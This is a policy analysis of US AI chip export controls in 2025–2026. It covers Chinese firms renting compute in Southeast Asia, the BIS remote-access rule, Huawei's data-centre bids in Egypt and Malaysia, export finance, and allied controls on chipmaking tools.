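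As the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced US AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). These trade figures are a clue, but they don't show who uses the chips. American cloud companies also build in these countries, and some of the imported chips serve local customers.

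Investigators learn more by comparing imports with the number of chips installed. Suppose a company imports 100,000 accelerators into Malaysia. Inspectors find 70,000 in its data centres and papers for the lawful re-export of another 10,000. Someone may have diverted the remaining 20,000, or they may be in a warehouse until a building with enough power is ready.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. It reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Epoch AI says Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. American authorities suspect that chips were diverted to China, but this remains an allegation.

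ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) gives a chronology from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected the company together with Singapore law enforcement. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments' promise in November 2026 to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" is not a charge.

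Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. Singapore therefore helped American investigators well before it signed any declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List two years after Commerce began its inquiry, and the Commerce secretary faced criticism for that.

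### Subsidiaries and tenants

The American licence requirement applies to Chinese companies wherever they take delivery, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cannot avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to buy 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, as ChinaTalk reports from documents that the US House of Representatives disclosed on 19 November 2026. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, returned every application without action.

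The licence requirement seems to have worked against well-known companies that applied openly. It works less well against a buyer that hides its parent company, or against a Chinese group that turns its foreign business into a nominally separate company.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad rather than own them. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In one documented case, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. It used a Jakarta company that had bought 32 racks of them (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*). TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called such leasing "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers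 who wanted the best hardware and a lawful arrangement.

Renting could give a Chinese company better chips than a licensed purchase. American licences for the H200 reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, while no limit applied to renting the newer Blackwells (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

### Estimates of rented compute

Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and King knows of none that reports it to the US government, so she estimated upper and lower bounds. By the end of 2025, American AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s were on the market. She subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the capacity that cloud companies had set aside for American AI laboratories. That left the equivalent of about 9 million H100s available to rent, and her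 upper bound assumes Chinese companies rented all of it. Her lower bound, 670,000, is the total of the leases that journalists have reported. She thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Its forecast of China's AI compute counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Singh, citing *Nikkei Asia*, reports that remote access could make up a quarter of the total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts rented compute at 1 million of 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 (22%) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32%). "A quarter" is therefore slightly high for 2026.

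In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total compute at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and remote access at more than a third of the total. In November, the newsletter used a new model and lowered the remote share to about a fifth.

| Estimate | Rented | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | 2.8 million | Over a third |
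| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

The 6 million follows from ChinaTalk's other two November figures. The estimates for 2026 agree fairly well on how much compute China rents and differ mainly on how much it has at home. But they are not independent, because the analysts draw on many of the same press reports and on Epoch AI's data about the same few sites. Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Analysts often infer who the tenants are, so one wrong guess about a Johor site could change the total greatly.

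Rented chips probably matter more than their one-fifth share suggests. They sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed six leading models by four Chinese developers and concluded that the companies had used Blackwell chips. If he is right, they must have rented or smuggled the chips, though his analysis can't show which.

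Not all of this rented compute is backfill. A Chinese company with many users in Southeast Asia might rent there even if it could buy any chip it wanted in China. If such companies would have rented 200,000 of the 1.2 million H100 equivalents anyway, only the other million would count towards the leakage rate.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

For years, BIS could have restricted these rentals by attaching conditions to the licences under which data centres abroad receive American chips. The Carnegie Endowment thinks officials did not use this power because they did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have treated overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation, according to TechSpot. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg,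 and BIS dropped it that month. For the next 18 months, companies in Southeast Asia built data centres on the understanding that renting to Chinese customers was lawful.

BIS released a replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it applies while the agency is still taking comments, in this case until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Suppliers now need a licence for chips that they know are going to a foreign data centre renting more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s but far fewer of the newer chips, by the figures in National Law Review:

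| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Each of the 32 racks in Jakarta has about 2.6 million TPP, so INF Tech's lease would have been nearly seven times the limit. The limit applies to all of a site's restricted customers combined, and sites that share work over a network count as one. Chinese companies could in theory rent just under the limit at many unconnected sites, but they would need nearly 1,600 sites to keep 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Unconnected sites also can't train one large model together, although they could run finished models for users.

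Enforcement depends on customer checks at two levels. A server maker that wants to sell to a data centre in Johor, for example, must obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide this, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. If the data centre passes and later rents the chips to Chinese companies above the limit, directly or through an intermediary, the data centre itself needs permission.

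Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that BIS has not said what happens to a company that applies in time but gets no answer. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh.

BIS also claims much of this renting was already illegal. It now reads its October 2023 rule, which banned chip exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, as covering data centres used mainly by Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". If the claim stands, an operator could face penalties for leases signed when officials appeared to allow them.

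### Gaps in the rule

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore move the computing it rents from Johor to Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies have preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. They may accept that risk if they can no longer rent chips in third countries, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to close the gap for US data centres.

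Data centres that send BIS certain information also need no licence for computing that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video in a social media feed. DayOne, which runs two of the three large Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is probably ByteDance. The same accelerators can rank videos or train a language model, so an inspector would have to know what software was running. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that a broad reading of the exception could make it a very large loophole.

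ChinaTalk modelled how far the rule would set back China's supply of compute for advanced training. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would put that supply a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute. The model measures chips, not the quality of AI systems, and ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

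Political will is also uncertain. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but Commerce has to enforce it. President Trump suggested that the Commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### Singapore and the Emirates

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to almost any buyer in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even one with no Chinese customers. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS named these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments each month.

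Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. The other four countries had not, yet the rule treats all five alike. The UAE had also signed, but it gets better terms. Exporters need a licence to send most advanced chips there, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and sales that involve only companies on an approved list need no licence. These terms come from changes that BIS made in July 2026, four months before the declaration.

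Signing therefore had no visible effect on how the United States treated either government. That treatment seems to have depended on where American officials thought chips might leak and on what each government had already arranged with Washington. But the favourable terms don't override the control on renting, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi that serves Chinese companies above 12 million TPP needs the same permission as one in Johor.

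### Whether host countries join the restraint

Singapore and Malaysia responded to the Megaspeed allegations with their best-known statements the week before the rule came out. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls" and was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. On 12 November the government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to iNews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026), citing Reuters.

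These plans suggest that American pressure can persuade a host government to support the restraint, but they mainly address diversion. A record of imports and power use would help officials find missing chips but would not show whether a Chinese company was renting the chips still in place. Malaysia earns money from those rentals, so it has less reason to stop them. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia probably hit hard.

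The data centres may comply even if their governments do not. Suppose an operator's Chinese tenants pay 100 a year, replacement tenants would pay 70, and its chips have three years of useful life left. Keeping the Chinese tenants would earn the operator 90 more over those three years, but it might lose its future supply of American chips. It will replace the tenants if that supply is worth more than 90. An operator that plans to expand would probably replace them, while one with ageing chips and no plans to grow might keep them until the chips wear out.

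Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials had expressed concern but before the rule came out. The rule also made it harder for factories to treat advanced chips by Chinese designers as uncontrolled. After it came out, TSMC and Samsung began pausing chip shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers, according to the *Financial Times*. Some of these shipments may resume once BIS grants licences.

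The rule could also push host countries towards other suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American policies that assume governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to American technology. The exemption for American companies may add to host countries' resentment, since a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor there can receive without one.

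For now, a host that wanted to switch to Huawei chips would struggle to find them. Huawei's entire 2026 output provides less compute than Chinese companies rent abroad, and Huawei cannot meet demand in China. Chinese tenants that lose their leases will add to that demand. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, but most large Chinese technology companies still depend on Nvidia's software for training, according to Singh.

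This makes 2027 a good time for the United States to apply pressure, but compliance that year would be weak evidence that host countries have joined the restraint. An operator that drops its Chinese tenants to keep its supply of Nvidia chips could take those tenants back once Huawei has enough chips to export. Chinese tenants would find it harder to return to Malaysia if Malaysian law required operators to identify who rents their chips and limited what restricted companies could use, because those rules would also apply to data centres full of Huawei chips.

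## Data-centre tenders and state finance

Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers, but in 2026 it competed for government AI projects in Egypt and Malaysia. By late November, neither government had publicly chosen Huawei. In both countries the United States responded by offering American technology, and in Malaysia it added public money.

### Huawei's offer to Egypt

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had answered an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres. Stan (2026) describes the offer in *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600 chips, either the same kind or the older 910B, for running finished models in two smaller clusters. It planned to build everything in 12 months.

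The centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi newspaper that carried Bloomberg's report. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2019. They offered software that uses a national population database to recognise people and vehicles.

An Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, so the whole order would have

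2,008 × 8,000 ≈ 16.1 million TPP, or about 1,015 H100 equivalents.

With 910Bs in the smaller clusters, the total would be roughly 950. About 300 of Nvidia's B300s would match the full order's computing power, and the 32 racks that INF Tech rented in Jakarta have five times as much. Huawei could fill the order with about 0.1% of its 2026 output.

The US State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. Sales of advanced American chips to Egypt have needed a US licence since 2023, so the administration could also decide which chips the companies offered and on what conditions. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public evidence that the three companies had agreed to take part or that Egypt had received a formal American offer, although some accounts written after the approach say that Washington made a rival offer.

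Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in a decade. He and President Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI but signed no concrete agreements, according to The Times of Israel's *Egypt to build $1b AI data center with Nvidia tech*. The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met a group of American data-centre developers. On 9 September he announced Egypt's first large AI data centre, which would use Nvidia technology.

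*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) presents this as an American win, but the project doesn't appear to be the one Huawei bid for. Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies (Nvidia's main partner in Africa) and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric would build the Nvidia-based centre and rent its chips to customers, whereas the tender was for the government's own computing.

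iAfrica's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* likewise treats the Vodafone and Cassava project as commercial activity, separate from the government's talks with Nvidia. Those talks concerned a memorandum on research, training and computing. Nobody had signed it in September, and it included no disclosed commitment to buy hardware.

Egypt could therefore still buy Huawei's chips. Hindi has said the government is working with several infrastructure suppliers. In October he told a conference that Egypt planned five to seven "mega data centres" over the next four to five years. iAfrica's *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030* reports the speech but names no winner of the tender, and Egypt does not seem to have announced one.

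The Nvidia-based project may also be smaller than announced. The partners plan a 20-megawatt first phase for 200 million dollars and eventually 200 megawatts for 1 billion dollars. Mohamed Magdy Allam, who runs an Egyptian data-centre company, says a 20-megawatt AI data centre costs 600 million dollars or more (EnterpriseAM, *A consortium is forming to take an equity stake*, 2026). In Riyadh, construction and infrastructure alone for a 16-megawatt first phase cost an estimated 200 million dollars (EnterpriseAM, *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew*, 2026). The Egyptian budget would therefore probably cover a building and its power supply, but not enough accelerators to fill it. Without a chip count, nobody can say whether the project will have more computing power than Huawei offered.

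### Malaysia's sovereign cloud

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Later that month Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later.

Malaysia returned to the idea with a much larger project, a "sovereign AI cloud" to hold classified and personal data inside the country. Its 2026 budget set aside 2 billion ringgit (about 486 million dollars) for the project. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was worried about the US Cloud Act, under which US courts can order American companies to hand over data stored abroad. The government picked the state telecoms company, Telekom Malaysia, to lead the project, according to Newspim, a South Korean news agency. Telekom Malaysia already worked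 closely with Huawei on cloud services.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's 910C, the chip that Washington had warned about, but that it was unclear how many the country would buy (republished in The Business Times as *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*). The newer Ascend 950 was still in limited production. If Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first government outside China known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones.

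The American warning depends on authority that the United States claims over a sale between two other countries. No government had yet tested that authority by openly refusing to comply, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (Stan, 2026). American officials also worried that Malaysia might use Huawei machines to process intelligence that other governments had shared with it. Malaysian security officials planned to visit Washington later that month, and the government was considering another tender that would give Nvidia and other American companies a more direct chance to bid.

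Anwar continued to deal with both sides. On 16 November he said in Manila that China had agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, including through technology transfer and training for Malaysia and its neighbours, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. Two days later he and President Trump announced that the United States would support the sovereign cloud.

The two governments described that second announcement differently. The White House said an American consortium "will build" the cloud (The Next Web's *US will build ‘Super Intelligence’ clouds for the Philippines and Malaysia*, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator mentioned only potential participation by American companies. It said Malaysia would decide the design, procurement and operation, and any American role would depend on Malaysia's procurement rules and on agreements not yet concluded (The Business Times' *US, Malaysia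 to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). The regulator's account is the better guide to what Malaysia has decided, because Malaysia will sign the contracts. By that account, Malaysia has accepted American help but has not chosen its chips or ruled out Huawei.

The United States intends to provide 50 million dollars in financing, along with technical assistance and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). The financing is about a tenth of the project's budget.

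Malaysia had a much larger reason to stay on good terms with Washington. It approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about 30 billion dollars) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is more than 60 times the budget of the sovereign cloud. Many of these data centres need American chips, and the United States had released its new licensing rule two days before the announcement. The timing suggests a link, but neither government has said the licences and the cloud were part of the same deal.

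### Two contests as evidence

Neither contest can provide a leakage rate, because the United States was trying to sell to both governments. If Egypt had bought Huawei's chips, they would have replaced chips that the United States might have sold, not chips that a club had withheld. A better test would be a case in which Huawei supplied a buyer that the United States had refused.

The contests do show that an outsider's bid can prompt a club's leading member to seek a competing offer. After learning of Huawei's offer, the State Department looked for American companies to make another. If a club were trying to limit the world's compute, this reaction could undermine the limit more than the bid itself. For example, if Huawei offered a country 1,000 H100 equivalents and a club member won the sale by supplying 5,000, the club itself would have added five times as much compute as Huawei offered.

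A government that wants cheap or well-equipped data centres therefore gains from inviting both sides. Egypt discussed AI with Xi and then met American developers. Malaysia secured promises from China and the United States within three days. Neither country had to choose Huawei to benefit from its interest. Members will find it harder to agree on a common limit if they expect buyers to bargain like this.

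The contests are weaker evidence of how much Huawei can deliver. In 2025 Huawei offered a few thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but Bloomberg found no sign of a completed sale. In June 2026 its head of cloud services in Latin America said it was studying whether to use the Ascend 950 there, but gave no timetable (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei's chairman has since said that it supplies limited volumes to some unnamed countries, so a few sales may have escaped notice. Supplying 2,008 chips to one government would prove that Huawei can export on a small scale, but it would not prove that Huawei could equip ten countries at once.

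If Huawei loses both contracts, that also would not show that American pressure worked. The buyers may prefer Nvidia's software, doubt Huawei's delivery dates or run out of money. Reporters learned of both bids from unnamed sources and, in Egypt's case, leaked documents, so the known cases may not be typical. They would not include a buyer that chose Huawei quietly or rejected it before a tender.

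### The American AI Exports Program

No lenders' group has publicly limited credit for AI compute the way the OECD Arrangement limits it for coal plants. Public lenders and sovereign funds are mostly being asked to help build more data centres.

The main American effort began with an order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It set up a programme to export "full-stack" packages, meaning chips, data storage, models, security and applications sold together. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to submit proposals during a 90-day period from 1 April 2026. Companies can apply as either of two kinds of consortium:

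- A pre-set consortium covers every layer of the package and keeps it ready to sell in many countries.
- An on-demand consortium forms for a particular opportunity and supplies only the layers that the buyer needs.

The commerce secretary selects the consortia after consulting the secretaries of state and energy, among others. An on-demand group might form for a tender like Egypt's, though the State Department's approach to the three companies may have had no formal link to the programme.

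The first deals under its newer name, the SI Exports Program, are modest. In November 2026 the White House announced more than 17 billion dollars of deals and investments in South-East Asia, but 12 billion of that was for Boeing aircraft. The Philippines agreed to work with the United States on a sovereign cloud, and its defence department announced a 37 million dollar contract with an American company for AI support. Brunei's network company intends to award a data-centre tender to the American supplier Vertiv, and nearly 1 billion dollars of the spending would go to American vendors (The Straits Times' *Trump unveils $17 billion of Southeast Asia deals for US firms*). Several of these deals are still only planned or under negotiation.

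The 2025 order also directs officials to support the chosen packages with federal finance. US Exim can offer export credit, and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can lend, buy shares in a project and insure it against political risks such as expropriation. In December 2025 Congress raised the limit on the DFC's total commitments from 60 billion to 205 billion dollars. US Exim's 2019 authorisation capped its outstanding support at 135 billion dollars and set a goal of reserving a fifth for competition with China in fields that include AI. These limits cover every kind of project, so they don't show how much the agencies have promised to data centres.

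The US government has also sought investment in the other direction, from foreign chip buyers into American AI. Under a draft chip rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026, foreign buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light rules, while larger buyers would have needed approval before applying for a licence. A company wanting more than 200,000 would have needed security promises from its government and a "matching investment" in American AI. Foreign governments and companies would have had to fund some of America's compute to get their own, so the rule could have increased the world's total while restricting individual buyers.

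### Policy banks and Gulf funds

China's main public export lenders, the Export-Import Bank of China and China Development Bank, have long financed the foreign customers of Chinese equipment makers. In 2004 China Development Bank offered a $10 billion credit line, which it later raised to $30 billion, to foreign telephone companies buying Huawei's network equipment. Either bank could finance Ascend data centres in a similar way, and the OECD's common terms would not bind it. It is unclear whether a Chinese bank backed Huawei's bid in Egypt.

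Chinese banks can lend far more than Huawei's available chips would cost. At an assumed price of 20,000 dollars each, the 2,008 chips for Egypt would cost about 40 million dollars. A credit line of 30 billion dollars would buy 1.5 million chips, about Huawei's entire output for 2026. For now, Chinese finance for buildings, power and foreign chips is a bigger threat to a lenders' club than Chinese loans for Ascend processors.

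The Gulf states have even more money available for AI, but they rely on American chips. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has announced several large projects:

| Partner | Announced project |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 5 billion dollar "AI Zone" |
| xAI | 500-megawatt data centre |
| Center3 | Programme to reach 1 gigawatt, starting at up to 250 megawatts |
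| Al Moammar Information Systems | 250 megawatts for 8.8 billion riyals, about 2.3 billion dollars |

These are commitments, not completed data centres, and Humain's partners may pay for part of them. In November 2025 the United States authorised exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to Humain and the Emirati company G42. If all 35,000 were B300s, they would provide as much compute as about 119,000 H100s, nearly 120 times what Huawei offered Egypt.

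The United Arab Emirates also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years and accepted security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment. A Gulf fund could therefore replace much of the money a lenders' club withheld, as long as the United States still allowed the chips to be exported.

### Where lenders have leverage

Restricting public loans can reduce AI compute only where projects depend on them. Suppose official lenders would have financed 5% of the world's data-centre spending. If they stopped and other lenders replaced 80% of that money, total spending would fall by only 1%, or by 5% if no one replaced any of it.

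In Malaysia, for example, Western cloud companies dominate the large data centres and use them mainly for their own needs, according to the country's second finance minister. These companies can pay from their profits or borrow from commercial banks, so a refusal by US Exim would hardly affect them. The refusal of a chip licence, however, could leave a finished building empty.

Licensing can restrict private finance without an agreement among lenders. In November 2026, before the United States published its new rule, deals to finance Malaysian data centres were slowing as investors expected tighter controls (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). YTL Power, whose group hosts Nvidia chips, lost about an eighth of its market value in a week as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

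Public lenders have more leverage in poorer countries. Egypt has about 15 to 20 megawatts of installed data-centre capacity. Four announced projects would raise this to 400 to 500 megawatts, but developers had committed to only about 20 megawatts of that by October 2026, according to Ahmed Ali Abdelrahman, head of an Egyptian investment company. He said the projects would cost 4 to 5 billion dollars and that the mix of funding was still unclear.

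Allam described the difficulty as circular. A developer needs customers before it can borrow, a finished building before it can attract customers, and a loan before it can finish the building. A public lender can break this circle by taking a risk that commercial banks refuse.

The need for dollars makes official credit even more important. Egyptian banks can lend pounds for construction, but developers need dollars to import chips and servers. Maged Ezz Eldeen, who heads PwC's Egyptian business, said those dollars have to come from export credit agencies or development lenders. If a $600 million data centre needed $400 million of imported equipment, an agency could support 85% of that purchase, or $340 million, under the OECD's terms. If every agency refused, the developer might be unable to equip the building.

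Even a willing lender may hesitate if the loan is in dollars and the data centre's customers pay in pounds. Suppose the operator earns 5 billion pounds a year and has to repay 60 million dollars. At 55 pounds to the dollar, the repayment takes 3.3 billion pounds. If the pound falls to 80 to the dollar, it takes 4.8 billion, leaving only 200 million for electricity and staff.

A data centre that rents its chips to foreign companies avoids much of this problem, because it earns dollars. Allam sees this as Egypt's immediate opportunity, since compute is scarce in the United States and Europe. Such a data centre could borrow more easily from a commercial bank or a Gulf fund, and is more likely to serve companies that train frontier models. A limit on official credit would therefore most affect data centres for Egyptian ministries, universities and small companies. Huawei's chips are most likely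 to be good enough for these buyers, and a Chinese bank could lend the money.

Lenders may gain influence over frontier compute if large cloud companies stop owning their data centres. Lamyaa Gadelhak, who chairs the global project finance group at the law firm Baker McKenzie, says these companies increasingly want the infrastructure off their balance sheets. Developers can finance the land, power supply and computing equipment separately, so a club could refuse loans for accelerators while allowing them for a substation. But commercial banks and investment funds would make most of those loans, so governments would have to regulate private lending, which the coal club never attempted, as well as their own agencies.

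## Whether the members of the chip controls have kept to them

Public lenders have not agreed to limit finance for AI compute, so the evidence on whether members comply comes from the controls on chips and chipmaking tools. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have kept their main controls in force since 2023. But the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, and the United States has let Nvidia sell China chips it had earlier refused to license.

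### Three sets of controls

The American controls of October 2022 cover AI accelerators, the tools for making advanced chips, and parts for Chinese toolmakers. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support production at China's most advanced fabs, even if the equipment is foreign. BIS at first updated the rules every year. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* dates the last substantive update to December 2024. The next was the rule on rented chips in November 2026, which does not cover chipmaking tools.

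Japan followed in July 2023 by requiring export licences for 23 types of tool, including equipment for cleaning, coating and etching wafers. The Dutch rules of September 2023 cover ASML's best immersion machines, DUV machines that print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's EUV machines already needed a licence.

The Dutch government used a clause in EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan amended an order under its foreign trade law. Neither needed the consent of the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto. But unlike the American foreign direct product rules, these powers mainly cover goods leaving Dutch or Japanese territory.

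| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main tool controls | October 2022 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Countries named as targets | China and others | None | None |
| Servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs | Barred without a licence | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows the widest gap. ChinaTalk reports that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to service equipment in these fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even if the same equipment could not be sold now.

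The members have also narrowed a gap in their controls on older lithography machines. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands updated its own rules in September 2024, and ASML then applied for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, cites this as proof that American pressure can work without a new law.

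### Chinese purchases of tools

Chinese companies bought more tools after the controls began. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines that were still on sale. They spent more than 13 billion dollars on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The memory makers CXMT and YMTC now have enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

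China's share of ASML's total sales fell to 29.1% in 2025 and to 19% in the first nine months of 2026. This is weak evidence that the controls had begun to work, because customers that had stocked up for three years would have bought less anyway.

The members have kept their strictest rule, as ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. They extended the looser rule on DUV machines in steps, and after each step buyers had time to order the machines that were still allowed.

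### American sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers. BIS had refused such sales by default, but from January 2026 it reviewed them case by case. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many H200s to China as it sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The US government was to receive a quarter of the proceeds.

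Trump said that allowing H200 sales to China would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers without harming national security. Officials who favoured sales also argued that Chinese developers would keep using American technology, and that Huawei would lose customers and the money to improve its chips. This argument about outside competition would be stronger if Huawei had chips to spare, but the company could not meet Chinese demand in 2026, so the H200s mostly added to China's computing power.

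Actual sales were modest, partly because China limited them. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months ending in October 2026. If all the money came from H200s at an assumed $25,000 each, Nvidia sold 96,000 of them. Together they would have about 44% of the computing power of the chips that Huawei makes in an average quarter of 2026. The true figure may be much lower, because the $2.4 billion could include sales of other chips. Nvidia has since said that it has stopped selling licensed H200s.

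These sales broke no agreement with the allies, whose own controls concern tools, but they reduced the effect of the allies' restraint. Suppose the tools that the Netherlands withholds would have let China make 100,000 more accelerators a year. If the United States sells China 60,000 a year, the Dutch give up all of those tool sales for 40% of the effect. For the Netherlands, this is as bad as a 60% leakage rate, except that a member supplies the replacements and an American company makes the profit.

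European politicians make this complaint often. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said the American position "doesn’t make any sense", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). His German colleague Bernd Lange has also criticised the position.

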